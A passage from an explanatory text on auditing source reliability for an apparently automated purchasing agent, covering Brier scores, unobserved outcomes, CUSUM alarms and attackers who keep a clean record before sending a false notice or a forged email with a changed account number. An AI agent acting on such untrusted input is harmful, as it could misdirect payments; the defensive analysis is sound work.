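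The last column leads to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome. With $s_i$ as the score of notice $i$, and $o_i$ as 1 if the notice was correct and 0 if it was wrong,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

A notice scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so the first row adds 94 × 0.0025 + 6 × 0.9025 = 5.65. The three rows add up to 27.05, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.135, where lower is better and zero is perfect.

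That number means little without a comparison. Across all carriers, 157 of the 200 notices (78.5%) were correct. A program that scored every notice 0.785 would match that share exactly, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which notices to check. Its Brier score would be 0.169, which is worse than the company's, so the company's scores contain some useful information. Changing the bottom group's score from 0.60 to 0.40 would improve the company's Brier score further, to 0.127.

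Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, developed the measure for weather forecasts. His version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only half of those that had put the chance at 80% or more. He also wanted a measure that forecasters couldn't improve by stating something they didn't believe. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster states $s$, the expected result is

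$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $s = p$. This is useful if carriers supply their own confidence with each notice, because exaggerating it makes their results worse.

However, the Brier score is a poor guide to rare and expensive errors. Suppose a carrier has a trust score of 0.9972 but is right only 99% of the time. The mistake adds just 0.00005 to its expected Brier score, too little to notice in a report. If the company paid 18,000 euro invoices based on the carrier's notices, it would lose an average of about 130 euros each time. The auditor should therefore also examine calibration close to each threshold the company uses, where there are often few errors to count.

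### Missing, late and disputed outcomes

All these tests need outcomes, and the company mostly learns the outcomes of inputs it acted on. Baron and Hershey note the same gap in medicine, where nobody usually knows how the treatment not chosen would have turned out. When the agent rejects a notice, staff have little reason to record later whether it was true. A score that is too low can then stay too low indefinitely, because the source's true notices are not added to its record.

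The company can check some rejected inputs at random. Suppose the agent accepted 160 notices last month, of which 152 proved correct, and rejected 40. A program picks 10 of the 40 by lot, and warehouse staff find that 7 were correct. Each checked notice stands for four rejected ones, so the estimated accuracy of all 200 is

$$\frac{152 + 4 \times 7}{200} = 0.90$$

The accepted notices alone would have suggested 0.95. Staff mustn't choose which notices to check, since they would tend to pick the odd ones. They also have to check the notices by looking in the warehouse, not by paying and waiting for a complaint.

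Ten checks at 20 euros each cost 200 euros and still leave a lot of doubt. The Wilson interval for 7 out of 10 is 0.40 to 0.89, so the rejected notices might have been good enough for small invoices. A company that rejects few inputs may have to collect checks for a year before it can draw a conclusion.

Late outcomes cause a subtler error if a source's mistakes take longer to confirm than its correct reports. Warehouse staff may confirm a delivery within a day but wait three weeks before declaring one missing, so last week's delivery notices will look almost perfect. The auditor can leave out every notice less than, say, 30 days old, whether or not its outcome is already known. The test will then always be at least a month behind.

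Some outcomes never become clear. Suppose 44 of a carrier's 50 notices were right, 2 were wrong and 4 are in dispute because the driver has a signature but the warehouse has no boxes. Counting all four as wrong gives a score of 0.865, and counting them as right gives 0.942. Both are above 0.857, the threshold for the company's small-invoice rule, so it can apply that rule without resolving the dispute. But if it skips warehouse checks for carriers above 0.933, whether this carrier qualifies depends on the disputed notices, and the company can settle that only by finding out what happened to the boxes.

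### Shared errors and changes in a source

The figure of 1,080 holds only for independent outcomes. If one scan at the depot produces 20 notices covering everything on a lorry, a faulty scan makes all 20 wrong. A record of 1,080 correct notices may represent only 54 correct scans, for which the rule of three gives a possible error rate of 3/54, or 5.6%. The auditor should group notices by their common origin and count each group once. This requires provenance records that trace each notice to its scan, which a carrier may not provide.

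Copying between sources is harder to detect, but shared errors can reveal it. If two carriers are each wrong 6% of the time, independently, both should be wrong about the same delivery in only 0.36% of cases. If they share many more errors than that, the errors probably have a common cause, such as the same underlying data. Agreement on correct notices doesn't indicate copying, because accurate sources agree anyway. Accurate sources also make few errors to compare. In 50 shared deliveries, the two carriers would average 0.18 joint errors by chance, so it may take years to find a pattern.

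Sources also change, and a forgetting factor only lets the score drift after the fact. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, raises an alarm. The program keeps a running total $S$, starting at zero, and updates it after every notice:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\, S+g), \qquad g = \begin{cases} \ln(0.20/0.06) \approx 1.20 & \text{if the notice was wrong} \\ \ln(0.80/0.94) \approx -0.16 & \text{if it was right} \end{cases}$$

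This version is designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 6% to 20%. Correct notices lower the total towards zero, and a cluster of errors raises it. If the company sets the alarm to go off when the total reaches 6, five errors in a row trigger it. While the error rate stays at 6%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $e^6$, or about 400 notices, which is eight months of deliveries.

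If the error rate rises to 20%, the alarm goes off after roughly 50 notices on average, and about ten of those will have been wrong. A lower alarm level would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. A rise from 6% to 8% could go unnoticed for a very long time, because this test is designed to detect a much larger change. After a genuine alarm, the company should restart the carrier's counts, which erases any progress towards 1,080 clean notices.

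### Attackers who choose when to lie

A carrier's employee who wants to steal could report truthfully on 1,080 cheap deliveries and then lie about the next one, worth 18,000 euros. Until then, the carrier's record would pass every test in the preceding pages. Even after the lie, 99.9% of the carrier's notices would have been correct, and the CUSUM would have risen by only 1.20.

The auditor can make this harder to hide by separately testing notices about expensive goods, which are the ones worth lying about. Weighting each notice by its value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, has a similar effect. If the cheap deliveries were worth 50 euros each, the carrier told the truth about 54,000 of the 72,000 euros' worth of goods, or 75%.

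But expensive notices are rare. If the company received only 12 last year and all were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%. A patient attacker could also send 12 honest notices and then a false one. For large payments, the company should keep sending someone to the warehouse, because that check doesn't depend on the carrier's past behaviour.

### Why a clean record can't validate a label

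Testing integrity labels in the same way cannot rule out a few harmful attacks. If staff examined all 6,212 emails that the purchasing agent received in March and found no attack, then by the rule of three, the share of attacks would be below 3/6,212, or 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Over the next 6,212 emails, that limit still allows an average of three attacks, and one could be enough to redirect 18,000 euros. Likewise, a clean period of any length is compatible with about three attacks in the next period of equal length.

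Even this is too optimistic, because the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant risk, and attackers respond to the system. If the company relabelled incoming email as trusted after a month with no known attacks, anyone who found out would have a new reason to send a false account number. The old emails don't show how often that would happen, because none of their senders had the same opportunity. Some attacks may also have gone undiscovered during the month, since a good forgery looks like an ordinary email.

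An "untrusted" label records who could have written the text, not whether the text is false, so the auditor has to test that access directly. For the register's account numbers, the auditor reads the database's access list and has someone without the necessary rights try to change an entry. A failed attempt rules out only the method that person used. But if one attempt from an outside account succeeds, the "trusted" label is wrong, even if every account number in the register has been correct for ten years.
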